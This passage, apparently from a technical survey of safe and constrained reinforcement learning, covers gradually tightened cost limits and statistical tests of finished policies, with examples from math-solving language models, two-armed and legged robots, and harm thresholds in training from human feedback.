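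This limit may never reach the target. If the model solves a problem only 30 percent of the time at any length, the method keeps all of those successes, so the limit stays at the length of the longest recent correct answer. Shperberg and colleagues' adaptive schedule avoids this by switching to the deployment limit near the end of training.

### Why gradual tightening is faster on a binary tree

Tzannetos and colleagues prove that their approach can greatly reduce the training needed on a simple problem. An agent walks down a tree with *H* levels, going left or right at each, and ends at one of 2<sup>*H*</sup> leaves. Costs rise from the leftmost leaf to the rightmost, and only the leftmost meets the target. At the start of training, the agent chooses left or right at random.

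Under the target limit, the agent earns a reward only if it goes left *H* times in a row. It learns nothing until it first does this, which takes 2<sup>*H*</sup> attempts on average.

With gradual tightening, the first limit admits the left half of the leaves. An attempt then succeeds exactly when the first move is left, so about half of the attempts succeed and the agent learns that move. The next limit admits the leftmost quarter, which teaches the second move, and so on down the tree. The number of attempts needed at stage *t* is

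$$K_t=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^{2}(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}},$$

where δ is the permitted chance that the stage fails and ε is how far the probability of going left may fall short of 1. With ε = 2/(*H* + 1), the total grows as *H*³. For 20 levels and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,400 attempts, compared with 1,048,576 under the target limit.

The theorem is about speed, and its guarantee for the final policy is weak. At each level, that policy goes left with probability at least 1 − ε, so it ends at the one leaf within the limit with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*H*</sup>. With the ε above, this bound is about 13 percent, and lower in very shallow trees. The number of attempts needed to raise it to 90 percent still grows as *H*³, but for 20 levels the formula gives about 1.4 million, more than an agent needs on average to find the safe leaf by chance. Gradual tightening regains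 its advantage in deeper trees.

The proof also requires leaves with similar costs to be next to each other. Suppose a three-level tree has leaves that cost 0, 10, 11 and 12 on the left branch and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the right, and the target is 0. Four leaves meet the first limit of 3, and three of them are on the right, so the agent learns to go right. The limit then falls to 1 and stays there, because the agent almost never enters the left branch, which contains the only safe leaf. An agent trained at the target from the start finds that leaf on one attempt in eight. As in the two-valley problem, training under the looser limit rewards the agent for choosing the side that the target later rules out.

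### Results on lava grids and math problems

The first experiments used the 12-level tree and grids in which an agent must reach a green square without stepping on lava. Each step on lava counts as one violation, and the target is zero. This target causes trouble for methods that use Lagrange multipliers, but this method doesn't use them. In the harder grid, the agent trained on 100 tasks that placed the start and the goal on opposite sides of the lava.

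Over ten runs, the adaptive limit consistently scored higher than a limit of zero from the start and every other method tested. The results were similar with a second training algorithm. However, a policy scores zero both for crossing lava and for never reaching the goal, so the scores don't show how often the final policies stepped on lava.

For the math experiments, Tzannetos and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, on two sets of word problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. They set the target length for each answer at 10 percent of the original for Qwen, and at 20 percent (SVAMP) or 35 percent (GSM8K) for MetaMath. During training, the models dropped most of their written working. When asked about a 30 percent discount on a $100 dog grooming, one model answered in full sentences at first, but by the end of training it wrote little more than "100\*.7=70".

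The table shows the share of test problems that each model answered correctly and within the limit at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Qwen, SVAMP | MetaMath, SVAMP | Qwen, GSM8K | MetaMath, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive limit for each problem | 74% | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| One adaptive limit for all problems | 63% | 62% | 48% | 46% |
| Exponential schedule over half of training | 55% | 48% | 20% | 10% |
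| Exponential schedule over 50,000 episodes | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty on length, with no limit | 69% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Target limit from the start | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In three of the four settings, models trained at the target from the start scored zero, much like the river agents that never left their starting tile. The faster exponential schedule also scored zero in those three settings, so gradual tightening helped only when it left the model enough time to adapt. Even the slower schedule did worse than a plain penalty on length, probably because it tightened the limit at the same rate for every problem.

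Tzannetos and colleagues also ran the SVAMP versions of Qwen on consumer hardware. On an Apple laptop chip, the model trained with the adaptive limit answered 74 percent of problems correctly within the limit, compared with 61 percent for the model trained at the target from the start. Accuracy regardless of length was also 74 and 61 percent, so nearly every correct answer from either model was within the limit. The 13-point gain therefore came from solving more problems rather than from keeping answers short. Answers averaged 3 tokens with the adaptive limit and 5 with the target limit from the start, down from 138 in the original model.

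These experiments limit the length of answers, and long answers aren't harmful, so the results don't show whether gradual tightening prevents harmful behavior. They are good evidence that it preserves skill under a demanding limit, although Qwen was less accurate than a version trained with no limit, which reached 91 percent accuracy.

### Raising constraint strength in robot policies

*PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradual tightening to physical safety in two-armed robots. The robots use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a movement by removing the noise in steps. PACT takes a policy that has already learned its task from demonstrations and makes it safer using only cost functions, which penalize movements such as poking an object with the gripper or holding a bottle out of line with a cup. It uses no further demonstrations and no reward for doing the task.

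For fixed multipliers λ<sub>*k*</sub>, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^{*}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k\lambda_k\,c_k(s,a)\Big),$$

where μ is the original policy. Each action *a* keeps its original probability in state *s*, scaled down according to its cost. Calculating the costs requires the positions of objects, which robots in use may not have. PACT therefore trains the network to imitate the adjusted policy, so that the finished robot needs only its normal sensors.

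The curriculum raises the strength of the constraints from 0 to 1 in steps, and each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Suppose a policy chooses equally between a safe movement and one with a cost of 1, and λ is 2. Four equal steps reduce the share of unsafe movements from 50 percent to 38, 27, 18 and finally 12 percent. A single step at full strength also reduces it to 12 percent. The change is gradual here because each step stays close to the previous policy, whereas in the two-route example a rising penalty made the optimal policy jump from one route to the other.

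Wu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited network capacity and data, training reaches the same end point whether or not the constraints are tightened in steps. In practice the steps matter because the network is imperfect and the robot collects its own training data. If the constraints apply at full strength immediately, a half-trained policy can move far from its original behavior and take the robot into unfamiliar situations. Training then continues on data from those situations, and without a task reward or demonstrations, nothing restores the skills the policy has lost. Wu and colleagues call this irreversible out-of-distribution collapse.

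On two simulated tasks, picking up two bottles and passing an apple between hands, full-strength training eventually reduced the success rate almost to zero, while the gradual version kept improving. This comparison covers only task success. The collapsed policies may have been safe, since a robot that no longer reaches for anything won't poke or drop anything. When the penalty multipliers were five or ten times too large, policies collapsed on most tasks even with the gradual schedule.

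### What the monotonic improvement theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove that no step of the curriculum raises the weighted total of the costs. They also prove that each step changes the policy by an average KL divergence of at most Δη Δℓ, where Δη is the increase in strength and Δℓ is the range of possible values of the weighted total. The theorem assumes that the costs are bounded, the multipliers are fixed, and each step finds the exact solution.

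At each step, the new policy is the one that minimizes the sum of its distance from the old policy and Δη times its weighted cost. The old policy is at distance zero from itself, so if the new policy had a higher weighted cost, the old policy would have the smaller sum. The new policy's weighted cost therefore can't be higher.

This comparison uses only the states that the old policy visits. The new policy may visit other states, where its costs could be higher, and the paper attributes collapse to this drift. CPO's bound includes an error term for this effect, but the PACT theorem does not. The weighted total can also fall while one of the individual costs rises.

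PACT doesn't enforce a limit either. Its formulation starts from limits *d*<sub>*k*</sub> on expected cost, but with fixed multipliers these limits only add a constant to the objective and drop out of the formula for the ideal policy. In the example above, whether 12 percent is acceptable depends entirely on how well engineers chose λ. Training may therefore complete the schedule and still produce a policy that exceeds the limit its users need.

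The main tests covered seven simulated tasks and four original policies. A run counts as safe if the gripper doesn't poke anything, no object falls freely by more than 5 centimeters, and no object tips by more than 60 degrees while the gripper isn't holding it.

| Original policy | Success before | Success after | Safe runs before | Safe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 45% | 73% | 41% | 65% |
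| 3D Diffusion Policy | 27% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| RDT-1B | 56% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 56% | 81% | 37% | 62% |

Wu and colleagues summarize their results as 31.0 percent fewer violations and a 30.7 percent improvement in success. These are large gains, but even the best policy did something unsafe in 35 percent of its runs. A policy can also succeed at a task while acting unsafely. After training, π<sub>0.5</sub> stacked blocks successfully in 92 percent of runs, but only 30 percent were safe. The table compares policies before and after the whole method, so it doesn't show how much of the safety improvement came from raising the constraints gradually.

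On real robots, the method raised the safe rate by 36.0 percent and task progress by 36.8 percent across four tasks, including moving eggs and fitting a heat sink to a graphics card. Each task had 25 trials, which is enough to detect an improvement of this size but too few to show that unsafe events are rare.

### Harm thresholds in training from human feedback

Safety training from human feedback gives language models a closer equivalent of a cost limit. People compare pairs of responses, and developers use these judgments to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a cost model that scores harm. The language model then learns to earn a high reward while keeping its cost below a threshold.

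Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, use this approach for models that take images as well as text. They train the cost model to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below zero, so zero is the natural threshold. The constraint they write applies to every response, but the training updates use the average cost.

An average is a weaker safeguard here than in the robot examples because costs can be negative. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is zero and the policy meets the limit. A robot's time in hazard zones can't fall below zero, so a safe crossing can only partly offset a dangerous one, but the cost of a very safe response has no lower bound.

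Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and caps it, because Ji and colleagues found that uncapped updates could make the model collapse. Their training curves show how it moves:

1. The original model exceeds the threshold, so the multiplier quickly rises to its cap.
2. It stays there while unsafe responses become less likely.
3. The multiplier, reward and cost then oscillate, as the theory of multiplier methods would predict, with the cost close to the threshold.
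4. Reward and cost settle, and the multiplier declines to zero.

A multiplier of zero suggests that the final model stays within the harm threshold without a penalty, at least as measured by the cost model. The threshold stays fixed throughout, and the penalty is strongest near the start and weakest at the end, the reverse of a schedule that starts loose.

With a fixed multiplier, results depended heavily on its value, and extreme values led to collapse or gibberish. With an adjustable multiplier, the trained model's responses beat the original model's in about 70 percent of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, regardless of the starting value. Those win rates show that the model became safer, but they don't measure what share of its responses are still harmful.

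### Fixed penalties and convergence proofs

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the threshold:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

They prove that the best policy under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least *R*<sub>max</sub>/ε, where *R*<sub>max</sub> bounds the size of the reward. With λ that large, the penalty for exceeding the limit by more than ε is greater than any possible gain in reward. If rewards can be as low as −*R*<sub>max</sub>, the possible gain is twice as large, so λ must double.

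In the two-route example with a limit of 1, any λ above 0.8 gives exactly the right policy, which takes the short route in one run out of five. A fixed penalty would also suit a limit that is gradually lowered, because no multiplier has to readjust after each cut. But the guarantee applies only to the global optimum, which training may not find. It can also require a very large penalty. If *R*<sub>max</sub> is 10 and the permitted excess is 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by trial, without reference to *R*<sub>max</sub>. They also note that their method enforces safety on average, not for each response.

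*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) proves convergence for a method that keeps the multiplier. The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. After *K* rounds, the bounds on lost reward and on constraint violation each contain a term that shrinks as 1/√*K*, plus errors from limited data. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly within the limit, which is plausible because a model can refuse harmful requests.

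Like the standard guarantee for multiplier methods, this one applies to a policy drawn at random from all *K* rounds, not to the final policy. The proof also treats every prompt-response pair as a separate case. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses, so the bound is far too loose to certify a real model. In their experiments, Du and colleagues either fixed the multiplier or adjusted it using a learned cost model instead of the human judgments that the theorem assumes.

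All three methods keep the harm threshold fixed during training, so they provide no direct evidence about lowering it gradually. The usual reason for starting with a loose threshold is that a strict one can leave the model without any reward to learn from. This is less likely here because a language model can already write helpful answers when safety training begins. The remaining risk is that the model learns to refuse too much. Ji and colleagues label harmful responses as minor, moderate or severe, which would allow a direct test in which one model trains against severe harm first and adds the milder levels later, while another trains against all of them from the start.

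### A limit on the cost model's score

The threshold limits a cost model's score, which can be wrong. When Ji and colleagues trained their cost model on 5,000 comparisons, it distinguished safe responses from unsafe ones with 66.1 percent accuracy. With 30,000 comparisons, accuracy rose to 89.7 percent. Training can make the remaining errors matter more, because a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe carries no penalty, and the language model will learn to give it if the reward is high.

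The use of comparisons is part of the problem. Pandit and colleagues note that 5 responses to a prompt give 10 pairwise comparisons but only 5 labels of safe or unsafe, and 20 responses give 190 comparisons but only 20 labels. As comparisons dominate, the cost model can give a harmless response a positive score because the alternatives were even safer. Zero then no longer separates safe responses from harmful ones, so lowering the threshold to zero doesn't have its intended meaning.

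They therefore trained their own cost model using only safe or unsafe labels, and compared it with the one from Safe RLHF, an earlier method for text-only models. Of the same 1,000 responses, the new model marked 898 as safe and the older one marked 230. Human reviewers agreed that 842 of the 898 were safe, so the older model had rejected at least 625 harmless responses. For example, the older model gave a high harm score to advice to call a locksmith, apparently because the response mentioned picking a lock.

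The new cost model made errors in the other direction. The reviewers found that 56 of the 898 responses it marked as safe were unsafe.

Results also look better when the same cost model is used for training and testing. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the method of Pandit and colleagues produced 14 unsafe responses and Safe RLHF produced 98, but those counts came from the new method's own cost model. When people compared responses to 1,172 prompts, the new method's win rate for harmlessness was 59 percent, counting ties as half a win.

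## Testing the finished policy before and after deployment

Many of the experiments above judge safety by a training curve that ends near the cost limit. The curve is an average, so it hides bad runs and episodes with very high costs. It also includes exploratory actions, the random choices a learner makes to find out what works, and the policy keeps changing over the episodes being averaged. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), for example, reports costs averaged over the last 50 episodes of training. The deployed policy may have higher or lower costs than such averages.

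In a sound test, engineers freeze the policy's weights and run it on fresh episodes at the target limit. The policy chooses actions exactly as it will in deployment, usually with exploration turned off. For every seed, the engineers report the mean cost and the share of episodes over the limit. They shouldn't reuse the episodes that helped them pick the best checkpoint, because the checkpoint that looks safest on those episodes does so partly by luck.

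Turning exploration off can make a policy unsafe. In the two-route example with a cost limit of 3, the best policy takes the short route on 60 percent of runs, for an average cost of 3. A robot that always picks that policy's most likely action takes the short route every time, for a cost of 5.

### How many episodes are enough

Suppose a policy breaks the limit in a fraction *p* of episodes. The chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

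$$p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A policy that completes 100 test episodes without a violation could still have a violation rate of up to about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 2,000 such episodes, that limit falls to about 0.15 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent, at the same confidence level, takes 299 episodes without a violation.

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this to tests with some violations. If *k* of *n* episodes exceed the limit, its upper end is the value of *p* that solves

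$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta ,$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error. At any higher rate, a result this good would have a probability below δ. A two-sided interval splits δ between this equation and a matching one for the lower end. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works even when violations are rare.

| Episodes over the limit | 95% upper bound, 100 episodes | 95% upper bound, 2,000 episodes |
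|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 0.52% |

These bounds apply to one frozen policy. For whether a tightening schedule reliably produces safe policies, *n* is the number of training seeds. Five safe seeds out of five leave an upper bound of 45 percent on the share of runs that produce an unsafe policy, and 20 out of 20 leave 14 percent. Lowering the bound to 5 percent takes 59 out of 59. Running more episodes per seed doesn't lower it.

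### Safe training data and unsafe policies

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, test both the data a policy learns from and the finished policy. Their policies imitate recorded episodes and the cost limit is fixed, but the tests of the finished policy would work just as well after a tightening schedule.

The first test covers the data. A neural network scores the recorded episodes for safety, and the procedure keeps those above a threshold. It then checks the selection using 200 randomly drawn episodes, each labeled only as within or over the limit. The procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of episodes are over the limit. If no threshold passes, it certifies nothing and falls back on a conservative selection.

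This certificate is not direct evidence about the policy. On a task with a swimming robot, 14.5 percent of the selected episodes were over the limit, but the resulting policies had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20. Even when every training episode was within the limit, the policies exceeded it on three of 20 tasks. Small imitation errors can take a robot into situations that the data doesn't cover. Similarly, a schedule that ends with a long period at the target limit provides evidence about training, but engineers still have to test the resulting policy.

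Haroon and Fleming first ran each policy for 100 episodes, with five seeds on each of 15 tasks. The average cost was within the limit on 12 tasks. They then ran the same policies for 2,000 fresh episodes each, and the average cost stayed within the limit on the same 12 tasks and over it on the other three.

The larger test was necessary to put a bound on expected cost. The bound they use adds two terms to the measured average. One depends on how much the costs vary, and the other is

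$$\frac{7R\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where *R* is the highest possible cost of an episode. With *R* = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this term is about 71 for 100 episodes and 3.5 for 2,000. A test of 100 episodes could never prove by this method that expected cost is below 25, even if every episode cost nothing. With 2,000 episodes, the bound was within the limit for every seed on ten tasks.

On another task, in which a point robot moves in a circle, the average cost over five seeds was 21, below the limit of 25. But two of the seeds exceeded the limit, with average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three averaged between 4.7 and 7.3. The task counted as safe in both the short and the long test, so running 20 times as many episodes did not correct the misleading average.

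Nothing measured beforehand identified the bad seeds well. The size of the selection, the share of the data it kept and the share of unsafe episodes in it each explained only about a tenth of the variation in cost. Haroon and Fleming conclude that a seed that misuses good data can be caught only by running its policy. They assume engineers have recorded data but may be unable to run policies. With a good simulator, engineers can find such seeds before anyone is at risk.

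Policies that stayed within the limit on average still exceeded it in many individual episodes. Across all tasks, the upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 24 percent for policies that had imitated only safe episodes and 22 percent for Haroon and Fleming's own method.

### The probability of a safe episode

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit at zero and report how often an episode has no violation at all. Their algorithm tightens as it goes. At each update, it finds the lowest cost *c*\* that any policy within the trust region can reach, then requires

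$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c^{*}\big).$$

If the current cost is 40, the lowest reachable cost is 32 and β is 0.75, the next policy's cost may be at most 34. With β = 1, the rule becomes CPO with a limit of zero. A smaller β leaves some room to improve reward.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that exact updates of this kind bring the cost down to the lowest achievable level. With β below 1, the reward also converges to the best available at that cost. The proof doesn't cover the neural network version, which uses estimated gradients. The table shows some of that version's results in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, averaged over five seeds.

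| Task and method | Episodes with no violation | Mean cost | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, SB-TRPO | 66% | 18 | 2.1 |
| Car to goal, CPO | 82% | 13 | −0.89 |
| Car to goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 54 | 2.6 |
| Car in a circle, SB-TRPO | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 |
| Car in a circle, PCPO | 89% | 4.4 | 12 |
| Car in a circle, CPPO-PID | 91% | 27 | 1.3 |

On the goal task, SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 would pass the benchmark's usual limit of 25, although a third of its episodes contained a violation. The last two rows show why a test should report both mean cost and the share of episodes with violations. PCPO, a relative of CPO, and CPPO-PID, a multiplier method, both had violations in about one episode in ten, but their mean costs imply that those episodes had an average cost of about 40 under PCPO and 300 under CPPO-PID.

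No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to problems that all the methods share, such as rare cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, and recommend adding safeguards in deployment. They also retrained the older methods with a higher limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the retrained policies used the extra allowance and were much less safe, without earning substantially more reward.

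### A test that can reject the model

For language models, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, make the final test part of the training procedure. Their method, HC-RLHF, works in three steps:

1. It sets aside some of the prompts for testing.
2. It trains a candidate model on the rest under a constraint stricter than the real one. The average harm score plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below the threshold.
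3. It scores the candidate's responses to the unused prompts and calculates an upper bound on the expected harm score.

If *ḡ* is the average score relative to the threshold, *s* is the standard deviation and *m* is the number of test prompts, the bound is

$$U=\bar g+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.29 for δ = 0.1. The candidate passes if *U* is at most zero. For example, a candidate with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5 fails with 100 test prompts, because *U* is 0.15, but passes with 400, where *U* is −0.18.

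If the candidate fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developers may go back to the model they started with. If the average score is approximately normally distributed, which is a reasonable assumption for large tests, the chance of returning a model whose expected score is over the threshold is at most δ.

That guarantee covers one attempt. If developers keep retraining and retesting until a model passes, each attempt is another chance for an unsafe model to pass. With ten unsafe candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of passing on fresh prompts, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one passes. Engineers who try many tightening schedules face the same problem and should divide δ by the number of candidates they intend to test.

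In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. The formula for clean tests gives an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate, just inside the promised 10 percent. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials didn't show whether it would reject an unsafe one. The procedure was also compared with Safe RLHF, which has no final test, in one run at each of five thresholds. Both methods produced safe models at the three loosest thresholds, but Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest.

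Like the harm threshold in Safe RLHF-V, the test limits only the average score from a learned cost model, so both can miss rare harmful responses and harmful responses that the model scores too low.

### When conditions change

All these bounds assume that the test resembles actual use. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and that prompts rare in training may become common. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar warning about a method that uses a small sample of prompts to set its penalty for harm.

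A policy that uses its whole allowance has no room for such changes. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that earns more reward at higher speeds but must not exceed a speed of 10. A policy that learned only from examples of driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit, while one that learned from a range of safe speeds drove smoothly below it. Conditions didn't change in this example, but the first policy's own small errors were enough to push it over.

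The margin a policy needs depends on how much its cost rises in use. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robot violated one constraint 11.66 percent of the time on the easiest terrain and 15.14 percent on the hardest. Its violations of a joint-position constraint rose from 5.22 to 8.16 percent. If the wheeled robot's cost rose by the same proportions, that cost would have to be about 19 or 16, respectively, at the end of training to stay within its limit of 25.

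Moving from simulation to hardware can have a much larger effect. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports 3.14 violations per second across a robot's joints in simulation and 10.04 on the real robot, mostly of torque limits. To allow for an increase of that size, the wheeled robot would have to finish training at a cost of about 8, and it might not be able to do its task at that cost.

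A runtime filter can reduce violations without retraining. The same paper adds one that adjusts the policy's commands to respect the robot's physical limits. Two versions of the filter eliminated violations in simulation and reduced them on the real robot to 0.80 and 1.32 per second. The remaining violations were of joint speed limits. A filter relies on a model of the robot, so it too can perform worse on the real robot than in simulation.

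Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed a check for robots whose dynamics change. They trained policies with a cost limit of zero while varying gravity, friction, mass and other properties between 0.3 and 1.7 on a common scale. They then tested the policies at values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. Their shield works as follows:

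1. If the robot is far from any hazard, its policy acts freely.
2. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions. A model that estimates the current dynamics from recent movements predicts where each would lead.
3. The shield subtracts an allowance for prediction error from each predicted safety margin. The allowance grows when recent predictions have been poor.
4. The robot takes one of the actions with the largest positive margins. If none is positive, it takes the least dangerous one.

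Most of the older methods gave erratic results under the new conditions, even with the true physical values as input. CPO and a method that tracks the remaining budget kept costs low but earned less reward. The shield, combined with a safety term in training, achieved a better balance of reward and cost across the tasks, but made episodes take 5 to 45 percent longer to compute. The evidence comes from simulation, with three seeds and 100 test episodes per policy.

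Kwon and colleagues also bound the long-run share of unsafe steps by δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that a prediction error exceeds its allowance and ε covers situations in which the shield finds no safe action. They set δ at 2 percent, so even if a safe action always exists, the bound allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The shield can only choose among actions the policy proposes, so the policy itself must still be reasonably safe.

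After deployment, engineers can monitor how often such a check intervenes. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting this rate because it can help show that a robot is operating outside the conditions the method can handle. Engineers could use a rising rate as a warning before violations become frequent.

### Measurements on physical robots

The most detailed hardware evidence for a constraint that tightens during training comes from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*. They trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, to climb stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. In their method, each violation carries a chance of losing all future reward, and that chance grows with the size of the violation. The maximum chance rose from 5 to 25 percent during training for most constraints, including joint torque, but was 100 percent throughout for collisions and hard foot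 impacts.

After training the policies in simulation, the researchers ran them on the real robot and measured how much of the time any joint exceeded its torque limit of 3 newton-meters. The table shows averages over four seeds, with ten attempts per seed on each of four obstacle tests.

| Version | Successful crossings | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for following speed commands | 79.4% | 0.5% |
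| Speed commands as another constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| As in the first row, with walking style enforced everywhere | 34.4% | 3.7% |

An average violation rate of 0.5 percent amounts to 0.3 seconds per minute. The rate was 0.08 percent on stairs approached from the front and 1.1 percent on the platform. The first version often would not climb stairs sideways, which probably helped keep its violations low there. The last row shows that stricter constraints can make another limit harder to meet. The style constraints included keeping the body level, which is incompatible with climbing, and the robot exceeded its torque limit more often when these constraints applied on obstacles.

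These results show that a policy trained with a rising penalty can mostly stay within a torque limit on a real robot, but they don't show that the gradual rise was responsible. Chane-Sane and colleagues also trained a version with the maximum chance at 100 percent for every constraint, and it learned nothing. But that test was only in simulation, on flat ground, and its penalty was four times the final value in the gradual version. The missing control is a robot trained at 25 percent from the start and tested on the same obstacles.

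Other physical robots have used schedules closer to a falling limit. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) trains several kinds of legged robot with more than ten constraints each. At every update, it sets each limit to

$$d_i=\max\big(d,\;J_c(\pi_i)+\alpha d\big),$$

where *d* is the target. With a target of 25 and α = 0.1, a policy with a cost of 60 gets a limit of 62.5. The limit follows the policy's cost down and reaches 25 once the cost is at or below 22.5. However, this training applies to a teacher policy, which uses information available only in simulation. The policy that runs on the robot is a student that learns to imitate the teacher. Even a proof that the teacher meets every limit wouldn't cover the student.

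*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) and *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026), two papers on a bicycle robot that jumps and does flips, describe training with wide limits that tighten as the policy improves. Breaking a limit ends the training episode, because on the real robot too much current triggers a shutdown and a hard landing can fracture parts. Both papers use the schedule to help the robot learn. A successful flip shows that the hardware survived that attempt, but a few successes give little evidence of how often the robot would fail.

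Some studies compare phasing in constraints with imposing them immediately. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) found that learning to stand up first and adding strong restrictions on movement later worked better than doing both in one stage. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a penalty that became active too early made training collapse and led to frequent violations of the limit on upper-body acceleration. Imposing constraints too early can therefore make a policy less safe as well as less capable. Neither study compares a robot trained under a falling cost limit with one trained under the final limit from the start.

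A hardware experiment with that control would need about 2,300 attempts for each training method, spread over many seeds, to distinguish a violation rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent at the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. Engineers could learn more from fewer attempts by recording how close each one came to the limit. If the limit is 3 newton-meters, a robot that peaks at 2.9 on every climb and one that peaks at 2.0 both have no violations, but the first has almost no margin.
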